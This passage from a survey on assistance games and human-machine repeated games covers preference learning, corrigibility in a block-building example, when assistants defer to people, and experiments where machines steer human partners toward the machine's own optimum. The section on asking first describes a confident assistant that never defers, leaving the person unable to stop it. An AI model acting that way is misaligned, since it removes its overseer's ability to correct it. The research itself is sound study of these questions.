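| Computation | At most 37% of what the best pair earns | Smaller games or more computing time |
| Coordination | On the order of $T^{-1/4}$, or $T^{-1/2}$ with a code | More rounds |

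Coordination is the only one of these losses that fades as the relationship continues.

### Preferences that react to play

All of this assumes that the players' actions don't affect the person's preferences, but sometimes they do. A worker may tire of whatever she drank yesterday, or start to want juice only after the assistant has learned to bring tea and coffee. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that in the worst case, the regret then never fades.

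In the example with two bells and three drinks, nature could instead choose each day's preference after seeing everything that has happened so far. The worker and the assistant may randomise, but only independently. A drink has a better than even chance of arriving when the worker wants it only if the assistant brings it more than half the time after at least one of the bells. The assistant can do this for only one drink per bell, so at least one of the three drinks has at most an even chance. Each day, nature makes the worker want such a drink, so the players earn at most 1/2 a day on average.

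At the end, at least one drink was the right one on no more than a third of the days. A pair of policies that ignored this drink would have earned at least 2/3 a day. The regret is therefore at least $2/3 - 1/2 = 1/6$ a day, however long they play. With $M$ actions for the person and at least $M+1$ preferences, the same argument gives

$$\frac{M}{M+1} - \frac12 = \frac{M-1}{2M+2},$$

which rises toward 1/2 as $M$ grows.

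The bound applies to exact regret ($\alpha = 1$). With two bells, it does not rule out the easier target of 63%, because 63% of 2/3 is 0.42 a day and the players might earn 0.5. With four or more actions, it rules out that target too, because 63% of 4/5 is slightly more than 0.5.

This version of nature always picks the wish that the players are worst at conveying. A worker who merely likes variety doesn't choose her wishes that way, and an assistant might even learn her pattern. The theorem shows that some assumption about how preferences change is necessary, but not that ordinary changes of taste are harmful.

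### What the guarantees ask of each player

In these algorithms, the person does most of the work. The assistant only has to know its own possible responses and see the rewards, and almost any learner that adapts well can fill this role. The person has to remember all her past preferences, solve a joint optimisation problem and stick to the result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already conceded that programming both players is "clearly infeasible in reality", although they thought the optimal strategies might help train people as teachers.

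If the person just follows her habits, part of the guarantee still holds, and the assistant learns to respond about as well as possible to any habits that rarely change. But if she rings the first bell every day no matter what she wants, the best response is to bring the drink she wants most often, which is right a third of the time if she wants all three equally often.

The assistant also needs to see the reward. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues write in their summary that it observes only the person's actions, but in their model it learns from the reward as well. The silent tea drinker would give such an assistant nothing to learn from. With a shared code, the assistant doesn't need rewards because the person communicates the whole policy, but an assistant that joins an unfamiliar group starts without such a code. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave two cases to future work: longer interactions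 under a single fixed preference, and assistants with private information of their own.

### Misjudging the person

An assistant that treats a person's actions as messages needs an accurate model of how the person chooses them. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show how a plausible but wrong model can leave the person unable to correct the assistant. In their example, a person and an assistant are building a shape from four blocks, two of which are already stacked. The tall shape needs one more block on top and one at the side, in either order. The low shape needs two more at the side. Each correct block earns 1 and each wrong one loses 1. The person places the third block and the assistant places the fourth.

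Suppose the assistant initially gives the low shape a probability of 1/4 and assumes that the person acts as if she were alone. Someone who wants the low shape would certainly place her block at the side, and someone who wants the tall shape would do so half the time. When the assistant sees a block at the side, the probability of the low shape rises only to

$$\frac{1/4}{1/4 + \tfrac12 \cdot 3/4} = 0.4.$$

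The assistant therefore puts its own block on top and completes the tall shape. If the person places her block on top, the assistant puts the last one at the side, which also completes the tall shape. A person who wants the low shape cannot get it. The same happens whenever the assistant's initial probability for the low shape is below 1/3.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose an assistant that expects the person to teach it. It infers that someone who wants the tall shape would signal this by placing her block on top, so a block at the side must mean the low shape. Both shapes are now available, and the person gives up no reward by signalling because the tall shape can be built in either order. They prove that when every goal has its own signal that requires no loss of reward, a single round removes all doubt and the players earn as much as if the assistant had known the goal. The paperclip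 game does not meet this condition, because the person has only three actions for infinitely many values of $\theta$ and sometimes has to give up reward to send the right message.

Other researchers have objected that an assistant which expects teaching depends more heavily on its assumptions about the person. The block game shows why. If a person who wants the tall shape doesn't think about the assistant and happens to start at the side, the assistant misreads her. The average reward, out of a possible 2 and with the low shape wanted a quarter of the time, is:

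| | Person acts as if alone | Person teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant assumes she acts as if alone | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Assistant expects teaching | 1.25 | 2 |

By this measure, the assistant does better by expecting teaching only if the person is likely enough to teach, which here means a probability of at least 1/3. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that an assistant that expects teaching responds more to what the person does, and so gives her more control even if its model of her is wrong. That is true in the block game, where she can place her next block differently after being misunderstood. But the objection is about how much she will achieve before she has worked out the code, when she may not yet know how to use that control.

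The derivation of the code also makes the demanding assumption that she would act on even a very small difference in value. The assistant imagines a person who is trying to influence a simpler assistant that occasionally makes mistakes. If the simpler assistant puts a second block at the side by mistake 2% of the time, starting at the side is worth only about 0.04 more to someone who wants the low shape.

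*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) raises a related objection. To teach a robot in the best way, a person has to consider how the robot learns as well as the task, so an ordinary demonstration may be easier for her. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect experienced users to start teaching whether or not the designers planned for it, in which case the assumption of ordinary demonstrations would also be wrong. In their simulations, the robot did best when it expected the person to be good but not perfect. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from it. One that expects perfection also learns little, because many different preferences lead to the same perfect path and the person can't show the robot which are hers.

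An assistant can also hedge in how it acts. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) compares two assistants in puzzles with doors, keys and gems. One takes the action with the lowest expected cost across all the goals it considers possible. The other picks a goal at random, weighted by probability, and pursues it. The first is safer when the quickest route to the most likely goal would put another goal out of reach. But in the one puzzle in the set where the assistants' guess about the goal was wrong, the first failed and the second sometimes helped. A single puzzle is weak evidence, but it illustrates how a calculation that is optimal for given beliefs can do badly when those beliefs are wrong.

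Another reply is to have the assistant learn the person's flaws too. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) gives the person two sets of hidden parameters, one for what she wants and one for her biases, and has the assistant choose its advice while uncertain about both. The method of Malik and colleagues also works for people who are not fully rational. This replaces a strong assumption with a weaker one, since the designers still have to describe the possible biases in advance. A bias can also be hard to tell from a preference. If a person always drinks whatever the assistant suggests first, she may like it or may just dislike saying no, and the assistant should respond differently in each case.

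### When the assistant should ask first

An assistant that may have misjudged a person can let her decide. Suppose it is considering an action that is worth 1 to her with probability 0.6 and −1 otherwise. The expected payoff is 0.2 if it acts and 0 if it does nothing. If it proposes the action and she correctly allows or forbids it, the expected payoff is 0.6. If she makes the wrong decision with probability $q$, the expected payoff is $0.6 - q$, so asking is better than acting alone when $q$ is below 0.4.

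An assistant that is certain the action is worth 1 expects 1 from acting and $1-q$ from asking. It therefore never asks a person who sometimes makes mistakes, so the person has no chance to stop it if it is wrong about the action's value.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, analyse this problem as a signalling game, in which an informed player sends a message and an uninformed one acts on it. The message is the person's choices in some decision problem. The assistant uses them to learn what she values, and then acts, defers to her or does nothing. It always remains under her supervision if she is fully rational. If her rationality is limited, it does so only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about her values rather than relying on a single best guess. Benavoli and colleagues derive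 this result for two models of limited rationality.

They also show that the person has no incentive to lie in their game, unlike the seller who exaggerated her value. An honest answer can still mislead if she has to choose between options she finds incomparable. Someone who can't compare two flats, one near her work and one near her parents, may choose the first today and the second next week. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a person who has to choose in such cases looks irrational to the assistant, and they therefore want assistants to allow for incomplete preferences. Seeming irrational would raise the assistant's estimate of $q$ in the calculation above and give it less reason to ask her. People who compare pairs of answers to train language models usually have to pick one, even when they find the two incomparable.

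## Experiments with human partners

The assistant in the block game failed because it was wrong about how a person would choose her first block. Every guarantee so far depends on an assumption about behaviour, for example that people respond well to a partner, plan ahead or hold correct beliefs about whom they might meet. Experimenters have tested some of these assumptions by giving people a payoff to pursue and recording how they play.

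Experimenters usually choose the payoff, so they know what each participant is trying to achieve, even when the partner doesn't. They can calculate how far the outcome falls short of that goal. But such experiments reveal little about people who are unsure what they want or have trouble expressing it.

### Reputation among people

In 1993, Andreoni and Miller tested the reputation model of Kreps and colleagues, in which a small chance of facing a tit-for-tat player sustains cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round. Players didn't know whether their opponent was rational and selfish or would cooperate for other reasons. Andreoni and Miller varied how far players could build a reputation and manipulated players' beliefs about the chance of meeting an irrational or altruistic opponent.

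Varying the scope for reputation helps to separate altruism from reputation-building. An altruist cooperates even if nobody will remember it, but a selfish player who imitates tit-for-tat to protect a reputation has no reason to do so if, say, the opponent changes every round. Players' responses to this variation strongly supported the reputation model, so doubt about an opponent's type can sustain cooperation among real people too.

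The participants also brought some "homemade altruism", a tendency to cooperate that did not come from the experiment. This makes the model more believable, because the unusual type it needs may exist naturally, but it also makes exact tests harder. Suppose players hear that 5% of opponents are programmed to play tit-for-tat, and 10% of the human opponents would play that way anyway. The real chance of meeting a tit-for-tat player is then 14.5%. With the payoffs used earlier for this model, defection is possible in the last 163 rounds if the chance is 5%, but only in about the last 58 if it is 14.5%.

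Andreoni and Miller also found that players' estimates of how likely an opponent is to be altruistic may be accurate. This matters beyond this game because the equilibrium theorems all assume a shared and correct prior.

After more than half a century of experiments on the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, it was still unclear whether cooperation declines with experience, as it should if players gradually learn to reason backwards from the last round. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, combined a meta-analysis of earlier experiments with a new experiment and found that the parameters of the repeated game significantly affect how much people cooperate at the start. If everyone reasoned backwards, they would all defect from the first round, whatever the parameters.

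The parameters matter in the reputation model, since a player who betrays a partner loses more when more rounds are left. But other explanations fit the same finding. People also cooperate in prisoner's dilemmas they play only once, where a reputation has no value.

Some losses that seem to come from uncertainty about a partner may be mistakes. *Facing the Grim Truth* studies people who play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against robots that punish a single defection forever. After defecting, a player has nothing to gain from cooperating again, yet some participants did so. Others defected after a run of cooperation, perhaps because they expected the game to end and wanted to defect first. Cognitive differences between participants predicted who played well and who made errors. There is little uncertainty about such an opponent, so comparing these players with a calculated optimum would overstate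 the cost of not knowing a partner's type.

### Algorithms in repeated games with people

A machine that repeats such games with people has to learn quickly, because few people will wait thousands of rounds for it to become cooperative. Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018), in *Cooperating with machines*, first compared 25 existing algorithms with each other in games with two actions per player. What an algorithm didn't know in advance was how its partner would play. They ranked the algorithms on six measures after 100, 1,000 and 50,000 rounds. On average payoff across all games and partners, some of the ranks were:

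| Algorithm | 100 rounds | 1,000 rounds | 50,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| S++ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bully | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Fictitious play | 2 | 8 | 14 |
| Generalised tit-for-tat | 11 | 14 | 22 |
| Exp3, a regret-minimising learner | 19 | 23 | 11 |

Generalised tit-for-tat is good at prisoner's dilemmas but adapts too little to do well in other games, especially long ones. Exp3 and other algorithms that minimise regret also did poorly, which fits the earlier point that external regret ignores how a partner would have reacted to different moves. Bully, which presses for the outcome that suits it best, earned a lot on average but ranked only 20th on worst-case score in the longest games. Only S++ was near the top on every measure at every game length.

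S++ computes a set of strategies from a description of the game and chooses among them. It sets a target payoff and picks a strategy that could reach it. After following that strategy for several rounds, it adjusts the target to what it earned. The experts algorithm of de Farias and Megiddo also tries each strategy for a while before judging it. In the game of Chicken, two copies of S++ first tried to bully each other, then switched to fair cooperation when that failed.

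S++ did much worse with people. Crandall and colleagues had participants play four repeated games of at least 50 rounds. When a person played with S++, both cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds. Pairs of people didn't cooperate consistently either, so S++ wasn't the only obstacle to cooperation.

The next version, S#, adds *cheap talk*, which means non-binding messages that don't directly affect payoffs. At the start of each round, players could send messages from a fixed list. S# uses them to describe the strategy it is following, and it prefers strategies that fit the partner's latest proposal. Across three studies, 220 people played 472 repeated games. In the last study, 66 volunteers played Chicken, a prisoner's dilemma and a turn-taking game with each other and with S#. The screen did not show which partner they had.

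Cheap talk doubled the share of mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and S#. Many participants couldn't tell S# from a human player.

Such messages would have helped the two surgeons, neither of whom could tell which equilibrium the other expected. But S# starts with a description of the game, so it learns about its partner's plans from the messages, not about unknown preferences. The study therefore doesn't show that talk would help a buyer and a seller, who gain by misstating what the object is worth to them.

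### Steering people towards an outcome

In Crandall's games people choose between two actions. Later experiments at the University of Washington used continuous actions and gave the machine no information about the person's payoff. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, ran three experiments with 20 people each. Participants moved a cursor left or right to make a bar on the screen as short as possible. The height of the bar was the participant's cost, which depended on the cursor position $h$ and on a number $m$ that the machine chose and the participant never saw. The machine observed $h$, and its own cost was $c_M = \tfrac12 m^2 + h^2 - hm$.

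The two cost functions neither match nor oppose each other, and the researchers chose them so that several solutions from game theory would lie at different points:

| Outcome | $h$ | $m$ | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Person leads, machine responds | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Each correctly anticipates the other's reactions | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
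| Machine's ideal point | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the machine adjusted $m$ step by step to reduce its own cost, at one of seven speeds. Each person played every speed twice, for 40 seconds each time. At the lowest speed, the machine didn't move at all, and the median actions were close to the Nash equilibrium. At the highest speed, it copied $h$ almost at once, and people moved to the outcome where they lead. They had in effect learned that the machine would follow them, and that leading it would cut their cost from 0.144 to 0.080 without raising the machine's.

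In the second experiment, the machine followed a rule for responding to $h$ and revised it ten times. Before each revision, it played two 20-second trials that differed by a constant shift in $m$, and measured how much the person's action changed. It then adopted the rule that would be best for itself if the person kept reacting the same way. But people also changed how they reacted. The rules moved significantly towards the third outcome in the table, although the shift in actions was not significant. This movement helped the person and hurt the machine, so a machine can lose by optimising against a partner who also adapts.

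In the third experiment, the machine tried out two slightly different rules of the form $m = Lh$, compared its own costs under them, and moved $L$ in the cheaper direction. After ten such revisions the median actions were close to the machine's ideal point. To see how this works, take the theoretical end point, $L = 5/11$. If one substitutes $m = \tfrac{5}{11}h$ into the person's cost function, the terms proportional to $h$ cancel, and what remains is approximately

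$$c_H = 0.40\,h^2 + 0.096.$$

The person's best response is now $h = 0$, which also makes $m$ zero but leaves the person worse off than at 0.080. The machine's final cost did not differ significantly from its minimum, although the final values of $L$ differed significantly from 5/11.

The machine found a good Stackelberg commitment by trial, without knowing the person's type, because people responded to each rule as if it would last. Someone who planned ahead could have raised the machine's cost whenever $L$ moved towards 5/11, much as the adaptable partner protected its payoff by acting like a stubborn one. Chasnov and colleagues saw no sign of people reasoning this way. Their design gave participants little opportunity or reason to do so, since they couldn't see $m$ and received a fixed two dollars however well they did.

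The machine also optimised only its own cost. At roughly $h = 0.07$ and $m = 0.27$, the person's cost would be about 0.040 and the machine's 0.021. Compared with the outcome where the person leads, this would halve the person's cost and raise the machine's by 0.001. None of the three algorithms is designed to reach that point, so the welfare lost here results partly from the machine's objective and not only from its lack of information.

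A robot can also steer people whose reactions vary. In *RILI*, Parekh, Habibian and Losey (2022) had a robot pass blocks to a person, who stacked them into a tower. The robot earned a reward for one particular tower but didn't know how the person would react to its arrangement of the blocks. Some people put the nearest block at the bottom, others put it at the top, and some started from the middle.

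The robot first practises with several partners. One neural network predicts the partner's next plan from the last few interactions, and another checks this prediction by trying to reconstruct the rewards. With a new partner, the robot keeps the movements it has learned, retrains only its model of the partner's reactions, and tries the movement that the model rates highest. Parekh and colleagues report that people in the user study built the robot's target tower within 35 interactions, whereas retraining everything can take thousands. Like the third experiment of Chasnov and colleagues, the study measures how well the robot achieves its own goal and gives little evidence of whether the person preferred a different tower.

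### Helping without learning the goal

The same kind of response rule can serve the person. *Achieving Alignment Through Adaptive Play* (Isa, Burden and Ratliff, 2026) studies a helper that should minimise a person's cost but sees only the person's actions, not the cost or its slope. The helper doesn't try to estimate the cost function. One example is an exoskeleton that supports a walker without measuring the walker's energy use.

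This seems impossible at first. Suppose the person controls $x$, the helper controls $u$, and the cost is $\tfrac12x^2 + \tfrac12u^2$, which is lowest when both are zero. The person's best choice is $x = 0$ whatever value of $u$ the helper holds, so the person's behaviour reveals nothing about $u$.

The helper avoids this problem by making $u$ depend on $x$. With the rule $u = 0.64 + x$, for example, the person can lower $u$ by lowering $x$, and does best at $x = -0.32$, where $u = 0.32$. The person has moved away from their favourite $x$ to get a smaller $u$, and the helper can tell from this where to go.

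Isa (2026), in a poster on the same work, describes the procedure in rounds, or *epochs*:

1. The helper starts from the latest pair of actions, $(x_{k-1}, u_{k-1})$, and draws a slope $L_k$ at random from a fixed set.
2. It commits to the rule $u = u_{k-1} + \nu_k L_k(x - x_{k-1})$, where $\nu_k$ sets how strongly it responds. On a graph of $x$ and $u$, this rule is a straight line through the latest point.
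3. The person adapts for $T$ steps and settles near the point on this line with the lowest cost.
4. That point becomes the start of the next epoch, with a new line through it.

The latest point always lies on the new line, so a person who finds the best point on the line can never end up worse off than before. If the helper alternates between slopes of 1 and 0 in the example, and $\nu_k$ is 1, the cost halves every time:

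| Slope of the line | $x$ | $u$ | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.64 | 0.205 |
| 1 | −0.32 | 0.32 | 0.102 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.051 |
| 1 | −0.16 | 0.16 | 0.026 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.013 |

So the person does the minimising and the helper only decides which combinations are on offer.

The proof that this works in general needs three assumptions about the cost function $f$. It must be smooth, meaning that its gradient (its direction and rate of steepest increase) changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance. It must satisfy the *Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition*, which requires the gradient to be large wherever the cost is far above its minimum $f^*$:

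$$\tfrac12\,\|\nabla f(z)\|^2 \ \ge\ \mu\,\big(f(z) - f^*\big) \quad \text{for every pair of actions } z = (x,u).$$

The lines must also be well enough aligned with the gradient. One way to state this is that the squared component of the gradient along the line is, on average, at least a fraction $\kappa$ of the gradient's squared norm.

A standard calculation shows why these assumptions are enough. On a smooth function, moving to the lowest point along a line lowers the cost by at least the square of the gradient's component along that line, divided by $2\beta$. By the alignment assumption, this decrease is at least $\kappa\|\nabla f\|^2/(2\beta)$ on average. By the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, that is at least $\kappa\mu/\beta$ times the remaining excess cost, so every epoch removes a constant share of the excess on average. In the table, $\beta$ and $\mu$ are 1 and $\kappa$ is 1/2, so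 that share is half.

For a person who adapts imperfectly, Isa gives the bound

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(z_k) - f^*\big] \ \le\ \rho^k\big(f(z_0) - f^*\big) + \varepsilon_\infty,$$

where $\rho$ is between 0 and 1 and $\varepsilon_\infty$ is a floor caused by noise in the person's actions. If $\rho$ is 0.75, less than 6% of the original excess is left after ten epochs, apart from the floor. A weak response from the helper makes progress slow, and a strong one amplifies the noise. The floor is not entirely a cost of not knowing, because a person with an unsteady hand would lose something even with a helper who knew the goal.

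This is much faster than the $T^{-1/4}$ rate that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove for assistance games without a shared code, but in their game the person's preference can change every round. Here the goal stays fixed, and the cost function has no local minimum worse than the global one. Suppose a walker likes a slow gait with strong support or a fast gait with little support, but nothing in between. If one is better than the other, the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition fails, and the helper could settle on the worse one.

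The helper also succeeds where consistency alone was not enough. In Bandyopadhyay and colleagues' game with actions A and B, an assistant whose action depended on the partner's would give the partner a reason to reveal their type. But the partner would have to notice this dependence, and a no-regret learner who takes the assistant's actions as given might not.

People responded to this dependence in the laboratory. Isa, Ratliff and Burden (2025), in *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum in a Repeated Human-Machine Interaction Game*, tested a forerunner of the algorithm with 140 participants, who moved a mouse to keep a circle on the screen as small as possible. The circle's radius was the cost, with a minimum of zero. The machine received only the mouse movements as input.

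In the simplest version, with 80 people, each side controlled one number. The machine started from one of eight wrong guesses about the best pair of actions, with ten people per guess, and revised its guess ten times. Each revision used two ten-second trials, one with a fixed $m$ and one with an $m$ that moved with the person's action. From all eight starting points, the median guess converged quickly to the true best pair, along a path that closely matched a simulation of people who respond perfectly. In three other versions, with 20 people each, one or both sides controlled two numbers, and the guesses again converged.

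The forerunner needs more trials as the actions gain dimensions, because it tests every combination of a human and a machine control separately. The largest version took five trials of 25 seconds per revision, or about 21 minutes for all ten revisions. With ten controls on each side, a single revision would take 101 trials, or about 42 minutes at the same pace. The 2026 procedure draws its lines at random instead of testing all of them before each update, though each line provides only part of the information the helper needs.

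These participants were well suited to the method because they had to pass attention checks, with five attempts at each, and saw their exact cost at every moment. In contrast, people may sense only vaguely how much energy they use when walking. Isa and colleagues call the prescribed cost a key limitation and suggest testing the algorithm next in assisted walking, where researchers can measure metabolic cost and compare the algorithm with methods that use such measurements.

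A machine can also directly estimate what the person wants. *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance* describes a robot that helps with wrist movements and estimates the weights in the person's cost function as they move. Twenty people completed five two-minute trials with this help, alternating with one-minute trials without it. For a representative participant, the estimates levelled off after about 20 seconds. They may still have been wrong, and they couldn't be checked against a known cost function because the experimenters didn't assign one. The comparison with unassisted trials can show whether the robot helps, but not how much more it would help if it knew the person's true cost function.

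Both methods work with a few numbers. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw and colleagues, 2025) studies a far larger assistance game in the video game Minecraft, where the assistant helps a person build something without knowing what it is. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, too many to go through one at a time, as the methods for known types do. The assistant learned by deep reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with neural networks, and could help simulated people reach goals it had not seen before. With its help, real people finished building in fewer actions. The number of actions shows how much work the assistant saved, but not how much more it would have saved if it had known the plan from the start.

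### Bargaining with private values

People had no reason to conceal what they wanted in any of these assistance tasks, but in a negotiation they often do. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) studied 243 people in 81 groups of three who traded coloured chips. Each player's chips had randomly assigned values that the other two did not know. On each of nine turns, one player proposed an exchange, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the others privately accepted or declined. If both accepted, one was chosen at random to make the trade.

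Each group played three games in random order, each with a different form of help from the same language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The *Advisor* proposed a move that the player could change. The *Coach* commented on a move the player had drafted. The *Delegate* moved for the player, who couldn't veto it. Players decided on every turn whether to use the help, and the other players couldn't see whether they had.

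The researchers measured the gain from trade as a share of the most that the group could have gained. People in an earlier study without AI had reached 0.537. Compared with them, the groups with help changed as follows:

| Help available | Change in the group's gain | p-value | p-value corrected for three tests | Players who would choose it again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor | +0.006 | 0.888 | 1.000 | 44% |
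| Coach | +0.026 | 0.506 | 1.000 | 15% |
| Delegate | +0.084 | 0.033 | 0.100 | 19% |

The remaining 21% of players wanted no help. Only the Delegate may have raised the gain, and that result isn't significant after the correction. The baseline groups also came from another study, so the type of help a group had in each game was assigned at random, but whether it had any help was not. Zhu and colleagues matched the recruitment, pay and interface, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

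They attribute the difference to human interference, because players often altered or ignored the Advisor's suggestions in favour of cautious exchanges. Accepted trades that began with the Advisor's help created an average joint gain of 3.20, compared with 2.68 for trades that players proposed alone. However, players chose when to use the AI, so the two sets of trades may have come from different situations. Time pressure may also have contributed, since the model took almost 11 seconds of a 60-second turn to answer, leaving players with the Advisor or Coach less time to think.

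In this game, players who didn't use the Delegate did not seem to be harmed or exploited when others used it. The trades that people proposed on their own created an average gain of 3.11 in Delegate games, more than in games with the other kinds of help. Zhu and colleagues also report that unassisted players gained 21.6% more when others delegated.

Players preferred the Advisor, and many said that they wanted to stay in control. Their preference would look like a mistake if they cared only about the value of their chips. The experiment assigned those values, but the players' preference about control was their own, and the welfare measure leaves it out. A designer who judged the assistants only by the gain from trade would therefore misjudge what these people want.

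Their cautious offers may also have hidden the chip values. In the human-only groups, people tended towards one-for-one exchanges, which seem fair. Someone who offers one red chip for one green chip reveals that green is worth more to them, but not how much more. An offer of seven red for three green reveals more about the strength of the preference. One-for-one offers can therefore have a similar effect to the seller's exaggeration, even though nobody made them to conceal anything.

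Zhu and colleagues compare each group's gain with the largest possible gain, calculated as if all values were public, which gives a benchmark for known types. Human groups fell 46.3% short of this benchmark, but not all of the shortfall is the cost of not knowing. When the language model played all three roles in simulation, with the values still private, it reached 59.5% of the benchmark, so people could have done better without knowing any more about each other. The cost of not knowing in this game is therefore at most about 40.5% of the possible gain. The cost was about 16% in the single trade between a buyer and a seller, but only two people bargained there, over one object.

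The true cost may be well below 0.405, since even players who knew all the values would have only nine turns and might still trade badly. The circle experiments have a similar benchmark, because a machine that knew the goal could choose the best $m$ immediately and a precise person would then reach a cost of zero. Both known-type results are calculated, and neither experiment has people play the same game with a partner who knows their type. People might not play as the calculations assume. For example, traders who can see how much everyone gains might refuse an exchange that benefits both sides because the other side gets more.

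## Simulations and tests of language-model agents

Researchers could only calculate how well the chip traders would have done if everyone's values had been known. With simulated people, they can measure how much knowing someone's preferences changes the result, because they write the preferences themselves and can repeat one game thousands of times, hiding the preferences in some runs and revealing them in others. But simulated people react only in ways their designers thought of, so they don't lose patience, misread the screen or gradually learn to handle the machine unless somebody programs them to.

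### Practising with copies

In 2019, researchers trained agents to play a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which players share a kitchen and serve dishes together. The agents learned by *self-play*, with each practising only with copies of itself. They did well with their copies and much worse with people. Everyone wanted to serve as many dishes as possible, so no preferences were hidden. But the agents didn't know how people would play, and they had developed conventions with their copies that people didn't share.

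Self-play causes less trouble in zero-sum games, where it pushes an agent towards a strategy that guarantees a minimum payoff against any opponent. It provides no such guarantee in cooperative games. For example, two copies of an agent that always says "Heads" coordinate perfectly, but either copy fails every time with a person who always says "Tails".

Later methods trained agents with a varied set of partners, including clumsy, half-trained ones, and the resulting agents worked better with people. But there is a limit to how much variety can help. An agent that has to say the same word as a person can probably learn which word people tend to pick, but it can only guess if its partner could be of any conceivable type.

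### Inferring what a partner values

Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, built a player that works out during play what its partner cares about. Everyone's payoffs in their games are public. What is hidden is how much a player values the payoffs of others. A *selfish* player values only its own payoff, and an *altruist* values everyone's equally. The new player, the *Bayesian Reciprocator*, values another player's payoff only as far as it believes that the other is a reciprocator too. If $R_i$ is player $i$'s payoff and $B_{ij}$ is the probability that $i$ gives to $j$ being a reciprocator, then $i$ maximises

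$$U_i = R_i + \sum_{j \ne i} B_{ij}\,R_j.$$

Suppose Alice and Bob take turns, and each can pay 1 to give the other 3 or keep the money. Bob, a reciprocator, will give if he thinks the probability that Alice is one too is above 1/3. Reciprocators start with a probability of 1/2 and divide the rest equally among the other types. If players take the wrong action by accident 2.5% of the time, Bayes' rule gives Bob these beliefs about Alice:

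| Alice's action | Reciprocator | Selfish | Altruist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives at the start | 66% | 1% | 33% |
| Keeps at the start | 5% | 93% | 2% |
| Keeps after Bob kept | 66% | 33% | 1% |
| Gives after Bob kept | 5% | 2% | 93% |

The same action means different things depending on what came before. If Alice keeps the money at the start, she is probably selfish, and Bob will keep his. If she keeps it after Bob has kept his, a reciprocator would have done the same, so Bob doesn't take it as evidence that she is selfish. If Bob had kept by accident and now gives, Alice's belief that he is a reciprocator rises from 5% back to 50%, and she gives again too.

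In the last row, Bob stops giving to Alice once he believes she is an altruist, because he values only the welfare of other reciprocators. This result is less attractive, since an assistant that followed the same rule would neglect its most generous users.

To interpret Alice's action, Bob has to know what she believes about him, which leads to the same kind of regress that Harsanyi's sellers face. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid this regress by having each player work out what an outsider would believe after watching everything that both players have seen. This works as long as both players have seen the same things.

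The first test of the reciprocator used a program that creates a new game for every interaction, with its own costs, benefits and number of actions. Tit-for-tat can't play these games because no action is labelled "cooperate" or "defect". Each population had ten players. From time to time, a player copied another's type, and types that earned more were more likely to be copied. When each pair met only once or twice, selfish players did best. With three or more meetings, reciprocators became the most common type, and average payoffs rose with them. With nine meetings, reciprocators stayed ahead of selfish players until the error rate reached about 30%.

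Reciprocators could also succeed when no pair met twice, if enough players could watch each other's interactions. Watching also helped them recognise altruists, who give even to players known to be selfish. Cooperation survived when more than 20% of actions were mistakes, but selfish players took over once observers misperceived about 7.5% of actions. Misperceptions did more harm because they leave two players with different beliefs while each assumes that they agree, whereas everyone sees a mistaken action the same way.

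In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the rivals included tit-for-tat, a more generous version of it, unconditional defection and strategies designed to extort the other player. The cooperative rivals broke down when the error rate exceeded 10%. The reciprocator still won at two to three times that rate because, after it has seen a partner cooperate many times, it treats a single defection as weak evidence.

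In the giving game, hiding the types reduces payoffs only slightly. Two reciprocators lose nothing, except through accidents, because each trusts the other enough to give from the start. A reciprocator that meets a selfish partner usually gives once and then stops. But this result depends on having a list of every type in the population, which is available in the simulations but not in real life.

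The selfish players are also easy to recognise, because they maximise only their payoff in the current interaction. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues argue that nobody can fake the reciprocator's behaviour without adopting it. But a selfish player who planned ahead could imitate a reciprocator until near the end, as the rational partner in Kreps and colleagues' model imitated tit-for-tat.

### Language models that play each other

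A language model comes with no such list of types. Earlier tests of language models in repeated games gave mixed results, and small changes to the instructions sometimes changed how the models played. Kang (2026) nevertheless argues in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* that models can reach equilibrium-like play without special training. Kang extends Kalai and Lehrer's theorem to players who don't choose the best response to their full beliefs. A "reasonably reasoning" agent updates its beliefs about the partner's strategy by Bayes' rule and, in the long run, responds almost optimally to those beliefs.

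Kang's main example of such an agent draws one strategy at random according to its beliefs and plays the best response to that strategy. This seems careless, but the loss is small when the agent is nearly sure. If $p_s$ is the probability it gives to strategy $s$ and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the expected loss, judged by the agent's own beliefs, is at most

$$1 - \sum_s p_s^2,$$

the chance that two independent draws differ. An agent that is 90% sure of one strategy and gives the rest to another loses at most 0.18. At 99% it loses at most about 0.02.

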